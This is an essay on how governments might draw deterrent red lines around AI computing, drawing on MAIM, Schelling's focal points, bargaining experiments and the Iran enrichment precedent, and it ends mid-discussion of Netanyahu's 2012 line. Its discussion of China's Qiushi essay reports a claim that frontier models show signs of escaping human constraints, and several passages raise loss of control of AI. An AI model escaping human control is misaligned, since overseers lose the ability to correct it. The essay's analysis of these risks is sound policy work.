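# Drawing red lines around AI computing: thresholds, salami tactics and the problem of observation

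## What a red line on computing is

A red line is a stated or understood limit whose crossing triggers a threatened response. States have long drawn such lines around territory and weapons. A red line on AI computing would apply to the machines that produce artificial intelligence. One government would threaten another with sabotage or attack for taking a particular step, such as training a model above a certain size or building a data center above a certain capacity. The government that draws the line is the deterring state, and the one whose AI work it limits is the developing state.

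### Deterrence and the parts of a line

Deterrence means dissuading someone from an act by making them expect a worse outcome from it. A state deters by denial when it convinces its rival that the act will fail, and by punishment when it convinces the rival that it will suffer enough elsewhere to regret the act, even if the act succeeds. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, gives arms supplies to a threatened ally as an example of denial and economic sanctions on an aggressor as an example of punishment. An attack on computing could serve either purpose. Wrecking a training run denies the developing state its model, while blacking out a city punishes the country that ordered the run.

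A complete red line has four parts: an act that the deterring state forbids, a trigger that shows the act is happening, a threatened response, and an assurance that the deterring state will hold back if its rival respects the line. People often treat the act and the trigger as the same thing, which does little harm when the act is an invasion. In MIRI's example of Taiwan, the unwanted act is a large-scale Chinese attack, and the implicit trigger is the start of one. With AI, a government fears that a rival will gain overwhelming power from an AI system or lose control of one. It cannot safely wait for either to happen, so its trigger has to be a separate, earlier and more visible step, which may be harmless in itself.

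The assurance gets less attention than the threat but matters as much. A state developing AI has no reason to stop if it expects sabotage wherever it stops. The assurance also requires the deterring state to tolerate all computing below the line, including some that worries it.

MIRI lists seven conditions for deterrence to work, and three of them concern the red line. The rival must be unable to commit the forbidden act without crossing the line, the deterring state must be able to monitor the line, and both must understand where it lies. The other four concern the threat and its target. The deterring state must have the capability and the will to carry out the threat, the penalty must outweigh the rival's expected gain, and the rival must be responsive to penalties at all. A state can meet those four conditions and still fail to deter if its rival cannot tell what would trigger the threatened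 response.

### How developers make and use a large model

A large AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, together with a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training means finding good values for the weights. It takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, which developers run on AI chips, processors that perform many calculations at once. Many of these are called graphics processing units (GPUs) because the design began in video graphics. One arithmetic operation is a FLOP. Chips that connect closely enough to work on one job form a cluster, and a data center is the building that supplies one or more clusters with power and cooling.

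Most models begin with pre-training. A training program shows the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next fragment, compares the prediction with the real text and slightly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. It repeats this across trillions of fragments, over weeks or months. Developers then train the model further by showing it good answers, rewarding it for answers that people or other programs rate highly, or setting it problems in mathematics and coding and rewarding correct solutions. Inference means running a trained model, whether to answer a customer or to do a long piece of work. Training and inference overlap because a model that learns by attempting problems has to run to produce the attempts.

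The total computing in a training run is the number of chips, times the useful operations each completes per second, times the duration in seconds. If 100,000 chips each complete 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, they perform about 8.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. Half as many chips reach the same total in 200 days, so a limit on the size of a cluster is different from a limit on the size of a training run.

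The same data centers can train, enhance and deploy advanced models. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington think tank, describes them as massive facilities full of specialized chips. An operator can switch a cluster from serving customers to training a new model by changing only the software. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy 2026) puts the year's spending on compute clusters by the biggest American technology companies at about $670 billion, or about 2 percent of US GDP, and worldwide spending on data centers at almost $1 trillion. A red line that growth alone could trigger would affect a good part of that spending.

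The purpose of a training run doesn't settle whether it is dangerous either. MIRI points out that a developer who wants a model that is better at programming will probably also get one that is better at AI research. A model's abilities can also grow after pre-training, through later training or software that lets it use tools and work in many steps. An honest developer may therefore not know in advance which side of a line a project will end up on.

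### Who wants a line, and why

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone if people build it with anything like present methods, made the best-known early proposal. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), an essay for TIME magazine, he called for governments to shut down all large GPU clusters and large training runs. They would cap the computing anyone may use to train a model, and lower the cap over the years as algorithms become more efficient. Governments and militaries would get no exemption. States would sign agreements to stop the work from moving abroad and would track every GPU sold. If intelligence showed a country outside the agreement building a cluster, the signatories should be willing to destroy the data center by airstrike. Yudkowsky also wrote that nuclear powers should be willing to run some risk of a nuclear exchange to reduce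 the risk of large training runs.

The proposal contains two different lines. The cap on training limits the number of operations, while the construction of a cluster triggers the airstrike clause, whatever its owner intends to do with it. Yudkowsky could use such a blunt trigger because the moratorium would ban all large clusters, so there would be no permitted ones to confuse with forbidden ones.

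*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) keeps the threat but drops the moratorium. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argued that great powers will sabotage any rival that makes a bid for AI dominance, because the bid puts everyone's survival at risk if the rival loses control of its AI, and its competitors' survival at risk if it keeps control of a vastly more powerful one. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. In their view, the AI powers are already in this position, since data centers are easy to spy on and hard to protect. Burying one would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, and insiders and hackers could still reach it.

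Their example of an escalation ladder runs from quiet spying to open conflict:

| Rung | Examples from Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on developers' workplace messages, personal devices and facilities |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights; secretly degrading training runs; making GPUs fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Open cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants; deleting code |
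| Physical strikes | Attacks on data centers or their power plants |
| Broader hostilities | Large-scale attacks on many data centers; threats to assets unrelated to AI |

Hendrycks and colleagues think that physical strikes are probably unnecessary, and want states to improve their cyberattacks to avoid them. They also propose limiting the damage by agreeing on the escalation ladder in advance, building large data centers far from cities, and using inspections to spare data centers that only run consumer AI services. These inspections provide the assurance that a red line needs.

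They describe the trigger in much less detail. The threat applies to "destabilizing AI projects", which they do not define precisely. Hendrycks later gave the example on social media of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research, which the paper calls an intelligence recursion. A table in the paper sorts policy problems into tame ones, which have clear criteria for success, and wicked ones, which are open-ended and change with each attempt at a solution. It lists preparing cyberattacks on data centers as tame and defining escalation thresholds as wicked.

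MIRI shares the worry behind MAIM but doubts that sabotage can deny a rival its goal. Developers watch training closely, and after an attack they can restart from a saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment plant, probably hit only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the few tabletop exercises MIRI cites, American and Chinese sabotage slowed both sides but stopped neither. MIRI grants that a high chance of losing a huge investment might still deter a cautious leadership. But if the lower rungs only delay a rival, the threat has to rely on punishment and on the upper rungs, where a mistake about the line does far more harm.

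### Why force asks more of the line

A state that responds with force to a new data center or training run must be able to show why this one triggered the response when the one before it did not. Switching on a data center is peaceful in form, so the reason for a forceful response is less obvious than when troops cross a border. The company did the same thing on a smaller scale last year, and its foreign competitors are doing it too.

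The developing state has to see the difference between the two sides of the line, both to comply and to interpret the response correctly if it does not. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of something larger. Allies and neutral countries have to see the difference too, or they will take the response for an unprovoked attack on a business. A government that expects trouble explaining its strike will hesitate to order it, and a rival that senses the hesitation can advance by salami tactics, in steps too small to justify a response. How exact the public wording must be is disputed, but people who do not share the deterring state's fears must be able to see some reason for drawing the line where it is.

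Detecting whether a red line has been crossed is a separate problem. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular because the threat depends on a line that the deterring state can already monitor, and the state would need the inspections to monitor it. Avoiding this circularity would require either a line that outsiders can monitor without permission or a threat against something other than the suspect project.

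### Where governments stand in December 2026

No government appears to have announced a limit on AI computing and backed it with a threat of force. Private warnings may exist, but a government that uses force needs to explain why to onlookers, and they would not know about a threat that only a few officials had heard.

Iran's language has come closest to a red line on computing, but the resemblance is superficial because the trigger is an American attack. *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026) reported on November 30 that Mohsen Rezaei, who heads Iran's Supreme National Security Council, had threatened to hit US-linked data centers in the Middle East if the White House ordered new strikes on Iran. *If attacked again, Iran will target US tech assets* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV, had carried the same threat in October. Rezaei chose the data centers for their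 value to American investors, and Iran would presumably threaten them even if they trained no models. *Local Americans Beg Iran to Blow Up the Data Centers* (Landymore, 2026) notes that Iran has already struck non-AI data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

China's official press also uses the term "red line", but in another sense. In mid-November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on global AI governance by 青原 (2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"). It warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and even threaten human survival. It calls for safety red lines that no one may cross, supported by laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. It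 sets no limit on computing and threatens no one. It also defends each country's right to choose its own form of regulation and opposes states that put their own security above that of others, a position that is hard to reconcile with any plan to police a rival's data centers by force.

Qiushi repeated the warning on November 27 in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), an extract on its website, so the wording was not a slip. It is less clear how far the warning binds the government. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) quotes the China analyst Matt Sheehan, who considers it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet but adds that some may read it as the journal's own view and that it contains no call to slow down.

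Domestic rules of this kind are easy to confuse with deterrent threats because both may use the same number or phrase. A regulator addresses companies under its own jurisdiction, can demand their records, and punishes violations through fines or courts. A deterring state addresses another government, usually without access to its records, and threatens harm that the other government may return. Export controls on chips fall between the two, because they aim to slow a foreign program, but the state imposing them does so by withholding its own goods, without needing to threaten an attack.

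Washington and Beijing have so far preferred talks. At a September summit they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. When the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A day later Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement covers military uses of AI and does not limit how much computing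 anyone may build.

Talk of force comes from outside government. In August, CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommended that the United States run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide variety of tasks. Such an exercise would fall short of a decision about when to intervene. A week after that recommendation, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) described a report by an Obama-era security adviser, perhaps the CNAS report, as a call to consider attacks on Chinese data centers.

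### What a line could measure

A government that wanted to announce a line would have to choose what to measure, and existing proposals suggest three options. One is total compute, the number of operations used to train a model, which Yudkowsky's proposal would cap. Total compute is somewhat related to what the model can do, but a foreign observer cannot determine it by looking at a data center.

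Hardware is easier to see. A line could limit the chips a state makes or buys, or the size of its clusters. MIRI favors moving the line back to this earlier stage, at advanced chip fabrication or the concentration of computing in data centers, and accepts that this would delay some of the other benefits of advanced AI. Satellite images can show a large construction site, but not what its owner will run there.

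The line could also be defined by a capability, such as Hendrycks's example of automated AI research. *Superintelligence Strategy* also lists sophisticated cyberattack and expert-level virology among its critical capabilities. This measure is the closest to what governments fear, but it gives them the least time to act and the least to observe. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and CNAS acknowledges that the arrival of AGI may not be a discrete or observable event.

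## Testing a line: focal points and four weaknesses

A government deciding whether to draw a red line around operations, hardware or capabilities needs a way to judge whether the line will hold. Most of the theory on this dates from the Cold War. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) asked how enemies who barely speak to each other can still keep a war within limits. He started with an easier problem, in which two people want the same thing but cannot talk at all.

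### Meeting without talking

Two people have to meet in New York on a certain day, but they haven't been told where or when and can't contact each other. Trying to predict where the other will go doesn't help much, because the other is trying to predict them. They need a place so obvious that each is sure the other finds it obvious too. When Schelling put the problem to an informal sample of people in New Haven, Connecticut, an absolute majority chose Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. He suspected that the location of the sample affected the answer.

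A focal point, such as Grand Central, has to stand out and be the only one of its kind. People given a map with many houses and one crossroads went to the crossroads, but most went to the house when it was the only one on a map with many crossroads.

He then gave the players opposing interests. Each of two commanders wants to occupy as much of an area as possible, and both want to avoid a battle. They cannot communicate, and each has to order his troops to a line on the map. The troops fight if the lines overlap or leave much empty ground between them, so only matching lines keep the peace. The map showed houses, several roads and one river, and 28 of 45 people drew their line exactly along the river. Among the others, 55 of 56 possible pairings failed to match. A road might have served as well, but there were several, and nobody could be sure which one the other side would pick.

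A red line on computing resembles the commanders' problem. The deterring state wants a low limit and the developing state a high one, but both may prefer any limit within some range to a fight. Within that range, neither has a reason to stop at one point rather than the next unless one stands out. Schelling saw the same difficulty in any retreat. A negotiator who has demanded 60 percent can fall back to 50 and hold there, but if he falls back to 49, the other side will expect him to keep conceding. Likewise, if a deterring state let one oversized data center pass, the developing state would expect it to let larger ones pass too.

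### Differences of kind and of degree

Schelling argued that tacit limits in war need to differ in kind from the alternatives, because differences of degree give the two sides nothing to converge on. In the Second World War, the great powers fighting in Europe held back their poison gas, largely without a formal bargain. Unlike "no gas", subtler rules such as allowing gas only against soldiers or only in defense would have raised questions about how much, where and in what circumstances. A failed first attempt at such a rule might have ruined the chance of any limit at all.

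His other examples follow the same pattern. In Indochina, the United States could credibly limit itself to sending the French equipment, because sending no troops is easy to recognise. If it had sent some troops, it could hardly have shown that it would send no more. In the Formosa Strait, the water's edge separated the Chinese Communists from the Nationalists, and a line anywhere on the island would have been unstable.

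Nuclear weapons were the hard case because, by the time he wrote, the smallest ones had become so small that some people described them as just another form of artillery. He largely accepted the technical point but still thought nuclear weapons were distinct, because both sides expected each other to treat them that way. In his view, a limit got its authority from that expectation rather than from any physical fact. He imagined a group of people who each write down a limit on the use of nuclear weapons and win a prize only if they all write the same one. They may restrict the weapons by size, target, method of delivery or anything else. He predicted that people who wrote simple, all-or-nothing limits would find others who had written the same thing, and that the rest would find few or none. This was a thought experiment, so it supports his argument less than the map results do.

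The reasoning also explains why a state might respond forcefully to an act that does little harm in itself. A few soldiers crossing a border may make no military difference, but if the other side lets them pass, it concedes that the border is not the limit, and it may not find another limit that both sides recognise. Similarly, a state that responds to the first data center above a red line is partly defending the line itself.

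Numbers aren't hopeless as limits, though. When Schelling asked 41 people to try to name the same sum of money as one another, all but three named a power of ten. Negotiators are drawn to round figures too. The countries that paid for the United Nations' postwar relief agency settled on a contribution of 1 percent of gross national product. But only 12 of Schelling's 41 people chose the most popular sum, $1 million. They agreed much more readily on the kind of number than on the number itself. Similarly, a limit of 10²⁶ operations would look more natural than one of 3.7 × 10²⁵, but 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ would look just as natural.

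### What later experiments found

Schelling's samples were small and, by his own account, unscientific. Controlled experiments began with *The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994). *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020), a survey of the field, concludes that many replications have supported his findings where the players' interests coincide. The results are much weaker where their interests conflict.

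The best-known challenge is *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008). The *Web Appendix to "The Power of Focal Points is Limited"* describes one version, in which people imagined choosing between Chicago's Sears Tower and the AT&T Building across the street. Two players who picked the same building would get $100 each. In the unequal version, one would get $100 and the other $110, and who got more depended on the building.

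A simpler version used real money and the labels X and Y. When a match paid both players $5, 76 percent chose X, so two players drawn at random would match 64 percent of the time. The experimenters then raised one player's reward for matching on X to $5.10, and the other's reward for matching on Y by the same amount. The expected rate of matching fell to 38 percent, below the 50 percent expected from coin tosses. When the larger reward was $6 or $10, the rate was 46 or 47 percent, and most players on each side chose the option that paid them more. But when the difference was ten cents, players who stood to gain from X were less likely to choose it than players who stood to gain from Y.

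Later experimenters got better results by making the game look like bargaining. Isoni and colleagues describe a game in which each player had a base on a nine-by-nine grid, with two discs of stated value between the bases. Each player secretly claimed one or both discs. If their claims did not overlap, both kept what they had claimed; otherwise they got nothing. In some games each base was closer to a different disc, which hinted at a division, and in others the layout gave no hint. The table shows how much of the available money the players could expect to collect.

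| Values of the two discs | With the hint | Without it | Gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84.4% | 46.7% | 37.7 |
| 6 and 5 | 64.8% | 48.6% | 16.2 |
| 8 and 3 | 51.4% | 45.7% | 5.7 |
| 10 and 1 | 36.9% | 35.0% | 1.9 |

The hint helped a good deal when the two discs were worth nearly the same. When one was worth ten times the other, it helped so little that the effect could have been chance. Raising the payments doesn't seem to help either. When other experimenters tripled them in the X and Y game, players whose interests conflicted made no more use of the labels.

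In the disc game, the players want different outcomes and one of them ends up with less. A further experiment separated these two features. In its cover story, a husband and wife must choose between two pizza restaurants without talking, and she will enjoy the meal more than he will at either one, but they have no reason to disagree about where to go. Pairs in this position reached agreement more often than pairs with conflicting preferences, even when one player got 17 and the other 4. For rival states, this suggests that a limit favoring one side may hold despite being unfair, and that the greater danger is a second plausible limit that the disadvantaged side prefers.

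In another version of the experiment, players could negotiate for 90 seconds by making visible claims and counterclaims. They rarely left money unclaimed, and they divided it as equally as they could. The layout mattered mainly when several divisions were equally good, and then it influenced who got the larger share. In its summary of the experiment, the American Economic Association compares the players to superpowers bargaining over spheres of influence.

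Students playing for a few dollars are a poor model for governments. Governments usually decide in groups, which may help them find focal points, since pairs of players did so more often than individuals. But they also have to guess how much their rivals value each outcome, and players in the disc game were less likely to follow the hint when they faced this kind of uncertainty. As in the experiments, prominence probably helps two governments choose between limits both could accept, but helps much less when they disagree strongly about which they want. A deterring state should therefore expect little from a limit that is merely memorable. It would do better with one that applies equally to both sides, because players who could negotiate cared more about equality than about layout.

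### Four ways a line can fail

Altman and Miller (2017), in *Red lines in nuclear nonproliferation*, drew on Schelling to ask which lines a rival can exploit. They wrote about states that threaten sanctions or force to stop others from getting nuclear weapons, and they found almost no research on the trade-offs between possible lines. They identified four weaknesses: a line can be arbitrary, imprecise, unverifiable or incomplete.

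An arbitrary line differs from the lines just above and below it only in what Schelling calls degree. The test is whether the deterring state could explain why a rival's small step over the line matters more than the step before it. If it could not, the line encourages salami tactics.

A red line is imprecise when it is unclear which acts cross it. The test is whether two governments that knew every fact about a project would agree on whether it had crossed the line. A ban on "destabilizing AI projects" would fail this test, because two honest officials could disagree about the same project. Precision is different from publicity, since a government can state an exact limit privately or a vague one publicly. It may sometimes be vague on purpose.

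A line is unverifiable if the deterring state cannot reliably discover whether its rival has crossed it, even if everyone understands the rule. Even an exact limit on the operations in a training run could have this weakness. A line passes the test if the deterring state would learn of a crossing in time to act and would have evidence it could show to others. It may be unable to show its best evidence if that comes from a spy it cannot risk exposing.

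An incomplete line leaves another route to the outcome it is meant to prevent. One can test for this by asking how a rival could get the feared system fastest without crossing the line. If a limit covers single buildings, for example, a developer might spread the work over several.

These weaknesses are matters of degree, and fixing one can make another worse. A deterring state could close every alternative route by forbidding all large clusters, as Yudkowsky proposed, but then it would have to threaten force over a lot of ordinary business. It could replace a vague phrase about dangerous capabilities with a number, which would be more precise but also more arbitrary. Altman and Miller also caution that when a rival crosses a weak line, the weakness may not be the reason.

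### Land grabs and gray areas

The broadest evidence that rivals look for such weaknesses concerns territory. *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman, 2015) compiled every case since 1918 in which one state seized land from another by fait accompli, taking the land and leaving the other side to accept the loss or try to reverse it. States gained territory this way far more often than by threatening another state into handing it over. Two-thirds of the seizures targeted a gray area, either an island awkwardly placed between the main territories of two states or a stretch where the border was ambiguous.

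He also studied two crises in detail, the Berlin blockade of 1948–49 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In his account, both sides spent much of their effort looking for moves that would gain something without crossing the other's line or opening fire. This differs from the usual view of a crisis as a contest of resolve. A state that holds the usual view will try to make its threat more frightening, even though its rival may be looking for gaps in the wording of the line.

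The two-thirds figure is striking because ambiguous borders and in-between islands presumably make up a small part of the world's territory. But it is a share of the seizures that happened, so it doesn't show how likely a state is to seize a given gray area or how many seizures clear lines prevented. Remote islands are also often lightly defended, and losing them does their owners little harm, so some might have been seized even with an undisputed owner. And a third of the seizures hit places in neither category, so a clear line doesn't guarantee that a place won't be seized.

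The data also give reason to doubt that every challenge will come in small slices. Altman and Miller note that most territorial gains since 1918 were single acts rather than part of a series by one state against another. The few exceptions include Germany's gains in the 1930s and those of several states in the Spratly Islands. Computing may differ, since companies expand it every year for commercial reasons and nobody has to plan the next step as a provocation. It is also much easier to see who holds an island than what a cluster is doing, so the territorial record is most informative about arbitrary and imprecise lines and offers little evidence about unverifiable ones.

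### Three conditions for the line itself

The three conditions that MIRI's checklist sets for the line cover much of the same ground. The first, that the rival cannot commit the unwanted act without crossing the line, amounts to completeness. It is hard to meet with AI, because a line around automated AI research would miss an ordinary programming model that turned out to be good at research too.

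The deterring state must also be able to monitor the line and detect a crossing in time to respond. MIRI borrows the term "breakout" from the nuclear field to describe the distance between an acceptable activity and a decisive advantage. Hendrycks expects a fully automated research effort to take months, long enough for rivals to notice and disrupt it. Others find it plausible that the effort would move too fast for that. If they are right, a line at the start of automated research could be useless even if rivals saw it being crossed, because they would respond too late.

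MIRI's third condition is that the deterring state can communicate the line clearly. A precise line meets this condition easily, but an arbitrary one might too, since any number is easy to state. MIRI has no separate condition against arbitrariness, although it discusses salami tactics and points out that AI's contribution to research will grow smoothly. Altman and Miller's list is the better guide to avoiding arbitrary lines, while MIRI's is better on timing and is a reminder that even an excellent line won't deter a rival that doubts the threat.

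A line can also pass all these tests and still direct attention to the wrong thing. In *Red Lines and Green Lights*, Lebovic (2016) argues that American debates about arms control focused on tangible measures, such as the nuclear balance and loopholes in treaties, and neglected what the Soviets actually wanted. He sees a similar preference in policy toward suspect nuclear programs. In computing, the easiest things to count may reveal little about whether a government is trying to dominate its rivals. A good line makes a response easier to justify and predict, but policymakers still have to judge the other side's aims.

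### Can a government make a line stand out?

Computing has few natural boundaries like rivers and islands, so a limit on it will probably have to become prominent over time, as the 38th parallel did in Korea. That line of latitude follows no river or ridge, but the United States and the Soviet Union had divided the country along it in 1945, and Schelling thought it became a powerful focus for the stalemate that ended the fighting there. He believed governments could strengthen a distinction by talking and acting as if it mattered. In his view, a ban on nuclear tests, or even long discussions about one, would help to set nuclear weapons apart, while careless use could erode the distinction.

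Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, uses a small game to explain how words can have this effect. Two people stand near an asset worth 99, and each decides whether to claim it. If only one claims it, that person gets 99 and the other gets nothing. If both claim it, they fight and each loses 1. When everyone expects the first person to claim, the second does best to stay back, since he or she would lose 1 by claiming. The reverse holds when everyone expects the second to claim. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither person can gain by changing course alone.

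In a third equilibrium, nobody knows whose asset it is and both people choose at random. Claiming must then have the same expected payoff as staying back, which is zero. If the other person claims with probability *p*, the expected payoff from claiming is 99(1 − *p*) − *p*, which is zero when *p* is 0.99. Both people therefore claim at the same time in about 98 percent of cases, and on average neither gains anything. A public statement about who owns the asset can move them from this outcome to one of the peaceful ones. The statement needs no enforcement, but each person must know that the other has heard it and expects it to be followed.

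A treaty could do the same for a limit on computing. One number is as good as another until both governments name the same one. Each then knows that the other knows it, and going over it needs explaining. A statute is weaker because only one side has adopted it, but a law that requires developers to report training runs above a certain size would still make that size familiar. Companies would plan around it, officials would learn to measure it, and foreign governments could read the law. Repeated use matters too, because once players have settled on an outcome, the effect can persist, as Isoni and colleagues note. Schelling observed that one strike settlement or debt agreement often sets the pattern for the next, even when there is little reason to copy it.

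Speaking first can help, even without the other side's consent. In one of Schelling's games, a player proposed the letter that paid him best, and the referee then stopped further talk. Eight of the nine people who received such a proposal chose that letter, since it was the only proposal they had. In a later experiment that Isoni and colleagues describe, coordinating gave one player 600 points and the other 200, and each preferred a different way of coordinating. The first player's preferred outcome occurred 19 percent of the time when neither could send a message, and 96 percent of the time when only that player could send a non-binding message. But the other player could not reply, whereas a rival government could make a counterproposal, which would bring back the ambiguity that the first announcement had removed.

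It could also make the question less clear. In one of Schelling's problems, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to divide a $25 tax without talking. Most divided it in proportion to income, $10 and $15. When he added details about family size and spending habits, most divided it equally. He noted that a negotiator who dislikes the obvious outcome can deliberately obscure it by offering several definitions for every term. A state developing AI could likewise obscure a limit on training by disputing which operations count.

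Taking red lines from law and precedent has another drawback, because people associate a number with the purpose it has served. Foreign governments may know that a figure determines when companies must file reports and still be astonished if someone bombs a data center over it. To borrow the number, a deterring state would have to make its new meaning as familiar as the old one. Prominence also has limits. Myerson points out that a leader can move people only to another equilibrium, because otherwise someone will gain by departing from the plan. If a government expects to gain from crossing the line even after the threatened response, no treaty or tradition will stop it from crossing.

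### A checklist for any measure

These questions apply to any proposed line on computing, whether it counts operations, chips or abilities:

1. Does crossing it change what the developing state is doing, or only how much? If only how much, what already makes that amount stand out, and for what purpose?
2. Would experts from both countries, given the same records, agree on whether a project had crossed?
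3. Could the deterring state find out from abroad, and show its evidence to a third country?
4. What is the best way to build the feared system while staying below the line?
5. How much time would remain between the crossing and the harm?
6. Would the developing state rather live with this limit than fight over it, and is there another obvious limit that it would prefer?

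## A precedent: lines on uranium enrichment

Uranium enrichment has more in common with computing than any other technology that governments have tried to limit by threats. Both advance gradually, serve civilian industry and take place partly out of sight. Governments also have a long record of announcing limits on enrichment. In June 2025 and February 2026, Israel and the United States attacked Iran in wars that were partly about enrichment.

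### What the percentages measure

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Almost all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, usually by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges, each of which separates the two isotopes a little. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to 3 to 5 percent, and some research reactors use fuel enriched to almost 20 percent. Nuclear weapons usually use uranium enriched to about 90 percent, known as weapons-grade.

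These percentages are a poor guide to how much work remains. Out of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. A plant that kept all 7 would reach 4 percent by removing about 825 of the heavier atoms. Removing another 140 would bring the uranium to 20 percent, 23 more to 60 percent, and a final 4 to 90 percent.

Real plants do lose some uranium-235 in their waste, and engineers measure the effort as separative work. Splitting an amount of feed *F* into product *P* and waste *W* takes *P*·V(*p*) + *W*·V(*w*) − *F*·V(*f*) units, where *p*, *w* and *f* are the shares of uranium-235 in each and V(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln[*x*/(1 − *x*)]. If the waste always contains 0.3 percent uranium-235, the formula gives these results:

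| Enrichment | Share of the work toward 90 percent already done | Uranium needed to make 1 kg at 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 0% | 218 kg |
| 4% | 66% | 24 kg |
| 20% | 90% | 4.6 kg |
| 60% | 98% | 1.5 kg |

The shares vary somewhat with the assumptions. *Blocking the Breakout* (Noronha 2024), a paper for the Jewish Institute for National Security of America (JINSA), a think tank that favors close US-Israeli military ties, estimates that 95 percent of the work is done by the time uranium reaches 60 percent. On either estimate, most of the work goes into the first three or so percentage points, from natural uranium to 4 percent, and little into the 30 points from 60 to 90 percent. A government that spaced its warnings evenly along the percentage scale would therefore issue nearly all of them after most of the work was done.

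### Reagan's limit for Pakistan

In September 1984, President Ronald Reagan wrote to Pakistan's ruler, Zia ul-Haq, that enriching uranium above 5 percent, the top of the range for ordinary reactor fuel, would endanger American aid. Zia promised that Pakistan would respect this limit. Within about two years, American officials knew that Pakistan had gone well beyond it.

The aid continued because the United States was using Pakistan to supply the Afghan fighters who opposed the Soviet occupation. Washington cut it off only in 1990, after the Soviet army had left. American officials understood the line and knew that Pakistan had crossed it, so a better threshold would not have helped. They wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan more than they wanted to enforce the line, even though they had threatened only to withhold money, which is much easier than carrying out an airstrike.

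### A weapon or the ability to make one

The United States and Israel disagreed about where to draw the line for Iran. President Barack Obama said that Iran must not have a nuclear weapon, while Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that it must not have the capability to make one.

Hymans and Gratias traced the disagreement to an assumption about testing. Netanyahu's position treats enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb as practically equivalent to a bomb, because a state could build a working weapon without testing it. Obama's position assumes that Iran would test a weapon once it was ready to assemble an arsenal. Hymans and Gratias judged it very unlikely that Iran would rely on untested bombs, as Israel is thought to have done, and concluded that Obama's line was easier to defend.

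Lebovic considers the danger of hidden stockpiles the most compelling objection to using a nuclear test as the trigger, although a test is conspicuous and can reveal a failure as well as a success. Iran could enrich enough uranium for several bombs, disperse it, and only then test one. An attacker would then have to find many hidden targets instead of a few large plants, in a country that might already have usable weapons.

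A ban on capability avoids the delay but is hard to define. Ephraim Asculai, of Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, took capability to mean having all the technical means and knowledge to build a bomb. In *Why Red Lines Are a Bad Idea for Dealing with Iran* (The American Interest, 2012), he argued that Iran had already crossed such a line, because it had enriched uranium to 20 percent and could reach 90 percent whenever it chose. He thought the American line, "breaking out" toward a bomb, was no clearer. It might mean enriching beyond 20 percent, for which Iran could offer medical or naval reasons, or designing the explosive mechanism, which the United States believed Iran had worked on until 2003.

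Military reach also affected where each government drew its line. Iran had built an enrichment plant at Fordow, inside a mountain, and Israel warned of a "zone of immunity" in which the plant could operate without fear of attack. Lebovic notes that Israel lacked America's refueling capacity and bunker-busting bombs, so to act alone it had to act earlier. Two allies with the same intelligence could therefore sensibly choose different lines.

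Israel had also moved its line several times. In *Red Lines in the Sand* (Foreign Policy, October 2012), the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison listed the steps that Israeli leaders had successively called intolerable: a civilian power plant, the technical capability to enrich, enrichment itself, and enrichment beyond a limited number of cascades (groups of linked centrifuges). Iran took each of these steps. Asculai (2012) wrote in *Can a Red Line be Drawn on Iran?* that crossing earlier lines had brought only verbal responses.

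### Netanyahu's line and the 2015 limits

In September 2012, Netanyahu replaced the vague language with a measurable limit. He held up a cartoon of a bomb at the United Nations and drew a red line across it with a marker. His limit was the amount of 20 percent enriched uranium that Iran would need, after further enrichment, to make its first bomb. Allison calculated from inspectors' reports that Iran would reach that amount in about six months.

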